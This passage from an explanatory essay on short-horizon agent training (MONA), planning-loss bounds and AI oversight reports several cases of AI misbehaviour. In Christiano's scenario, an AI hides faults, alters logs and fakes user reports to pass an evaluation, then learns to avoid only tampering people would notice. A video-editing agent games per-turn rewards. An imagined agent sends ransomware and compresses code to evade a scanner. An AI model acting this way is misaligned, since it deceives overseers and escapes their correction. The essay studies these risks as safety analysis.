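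MONA may also reduce performance. It would probably not have produced Move 37, because no human overseer would have approved the move in advance. For this reason, the researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think the possible harm is limited and would try better monitoring first. They make an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them. That advice dates from January 2025, and agents' task time horizons have grown many times over since then, so for some uses MONA's benefits may already outweigh the lost performance.

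### The rising price of imposed myopia

Pressure against short-sighted designs should grow as data accumulates. In the planning-loss bound, the loss from looking too few steps ahead, H − h, doesn't depend on the amount of data, while the loss from model error shrinks with more data. The table uses the earlier example with an evaluation horizon of 100 steps and compares an agent whose planning horizon is fixed at 10 steps with one whose owner always chooses the best horizon.

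| Samples per state–action pair | Bound on loss at 10 steps | Bound at the best horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| 100,000 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 6.8 |
| 1,090,000 | 90.5 | 50.0 | 40.5 |
| 100,000,000 | 90.1 | 5.2 | 84.8 |

At 10,000 samples, myopia adds no loss, because the owner would have chosen a 10-step horizon anyway. At 100 million, almost all the remaining loss comes from the short horizon. An owner who keeps the short-sighted agent therefore gives up more and more as samples increase, even though the agent itself has not become worse. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual loss from myopia could be far lower. It is zero for an agent that orders only fresh bread.

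The bound assumes that nothing replaces the missing foresight, but in MONA, approval replaces it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent finds the best policy if approval equals the true value of continuing in the best possible way. If approval instead equals the value of continuing as some expert would, the agent does at least as well as that expert in every situation.

An overseer's scores will usually contain errors. If no score is off by more than e, the agent may pick an action up to 2e worse than the best one at each step, so over an effective horizon of H steps it loses at most 2eH in total. With a horizon of 100 daily steps and scores within 10p of the true values, the loss is at most £20. The loss from using MONA therefore depends on how well the overseer predicts, and it stays small only if overseers improve along with the models that rivals use.

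### Why builders might lengthen their evaluations

Human approval is also expensive. *TRCA* (2026) notes that step-by-step feedback from people requires many labels, and that automatic versions often get their labels from repeated rollouts or tree search. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduces a method that revises the value of individual steps in hindsight, which is the kind of feedback MONA rules out.

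*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that rewarding only final outcomes leaves long tasks open to hacking, and that the remedies concentrate on detailed feedback about each step. This doesn't necessarily favour MONA, because detailed feedback doesn't make an agent myopic. The ordinary agents in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments received it and still learned multi-step hacks. Descriptions of training methods also don't reliably show which methods credit individual steps. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), GRPO, a training algorithm that researchers usually describe as rewarding outcomes, does so as a side effect.

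Agents can also game quick feedback. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes agents that edit video and receive a reward from an AI judge for the quality of each turn. When this reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising while the reward for the finished result fell. In response, the researchers phased out the per-turn reward early in training and relied only on the reward for the finished result. On three types of task, this scored 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from rewarding the finished result throughout. On a fourth type, it improved the model by 0.141, compared with 0.050.

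In a reply to Barak and Edelman's essay, under the heading *Mechanism 1*, Christiano argues that the same response could produce agents with long-term goals that nobody wanted. Suppose a company uses an AI to write software. The company can judge the code by reading it, or it can run the code and see what users say in the first hour. Running the code is usually much more informative, and this advantage grows as the AI's decisions become harder for people to evaluate. But judging the code this way also rewards the AI for hiding faults, altering logs and faking user reports during that hour.

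Months later, the company discovers some of this tampering, labels it as bad behaviour and trains the AI on those examples. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people would later notice. In the second case, it cares about events long after the hour is over, although the company only wanted a short task done.

Selection can have the same effect without that retraining. If 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever tampering benefits them within the hour, while the 5% with long-term goals behave well to avoid discovery, a company that discards the tamperers keeps the 5%. Christiano compares this to overfitting, because an AI trained on whether people eventually noticed a problem becomes fitted to that criterion. Each time a company lengthens the evaluation, it removes the failures that people can find and correct, and could leave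 only those they can't. Christiano's wild guess was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a serious problem with roughly current techniques.

Better prediction makes this outcome more likely, since an AI can avoid later discovery only if it can foresee what people will check. But the process starts when people lengthen the evaluation because the short one failed, not when prediction improves.

Edelman replied that this requires companies to ignore a known danger. Even a superhuman AI would find it hard to hide tampering almost perfectly, so people would notice some of the damage and become alarmed. The company using the AI would also suffer much of the harm, as it would if it employed a dishonest accountant, so it would have good reason to act.

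Christiano agreed that people would notice some tampering, but doubted that noticing would lead them to remove the cause. A company can often quickly train away a problem common enough to hurt profits, but doing so teaches the AI to tamper more carefully. Christiano expected companies to adopt an easy technical solution if one existed. He also thought that experiments could probably show whether a model had stopped tampering or had only learned what its evaluators check. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether companies will run such experiments before they rely on the fix.

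### Whether overseers can keep up

Overseers' foresight can also improve, and people can often recognise a good step that they could not have thought of, as in Carlsmith's billion-dollar example. Carlsmith adds that much useful safety research, such as finding bugs or running short experiments, doesn't require an AI with long-term goals. If an AI that wants only immediate approval fools its overseer, the likely result is a plan that looks good but fails, which is less alarming than a plan to take control.

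AI assistants could help overseers judge steps, but only if the assistants explain their reasons. An assistant that just says "approve this" has the same defect as the prediction market, even if it is usually right. Oversight therefore depends on whether people's ability to understand strategies keeps up with the agent's ability to find them. A general improvement in world models helps both, but not necessarily by the same amount.

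### What three responses would require

One response is to keep the agent's objective short, as Holtman and Farquhar and colleagues propose. This works only if the trained agent adopts the short objective that its training rewards, and overseers can judge its steps without looking at the results. Owners also have to keep accepting the loss in performance as it grows. That last condition may be hard to meet, because MONA has an intermediate form in which the agent counts M further steps of real reward before approval takes over. When approval was noisy in Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon improved performance, but the hack returned at still longer ones. A company under pressure could raise M a little at a time without deciding to build a long-term planner.

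Another response is to prohibit sufficiently capable long-term planners, as Cohen and colleagues propose. Regulators would have to identify such an agent before anyone finished building it, since the proposal rests on the claim that testing can't show whether one is safe. Measuring how many steps the agent looks ahead would not be enough, because its value function can estimate rewards far beyond those steps. Inspectors would need to know what the agent had learned to maximise and how. The resources for building these planners would also have to remain scarce enough to control. Countries that complied would have to give up the same growing benefits of long-term planning as an owner who imposes myopia voluntarily.

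Developers could instead accept long horizons and oversee whole courses of action. This keeps the performance that short-sighted agents lose, and it can work when failures are visible and reversible. OpenAI, for instance, noticed its long-task model taking unwanted actions during limited internal use. But overseers would have to recognise a bad strategy even when each step looks harmless, and before the damage became permanent.

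Developers would also have to be careful about training on what a monitor detects. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent, trained to make money, that starts sending ransomware by email until a scanner detects the malicious code. If developers then penalize the agent in ordinary training for code the scanner detects, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A monitor is therefore more useful for alerting people who will look for the cause than for supplying a penalty. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind.
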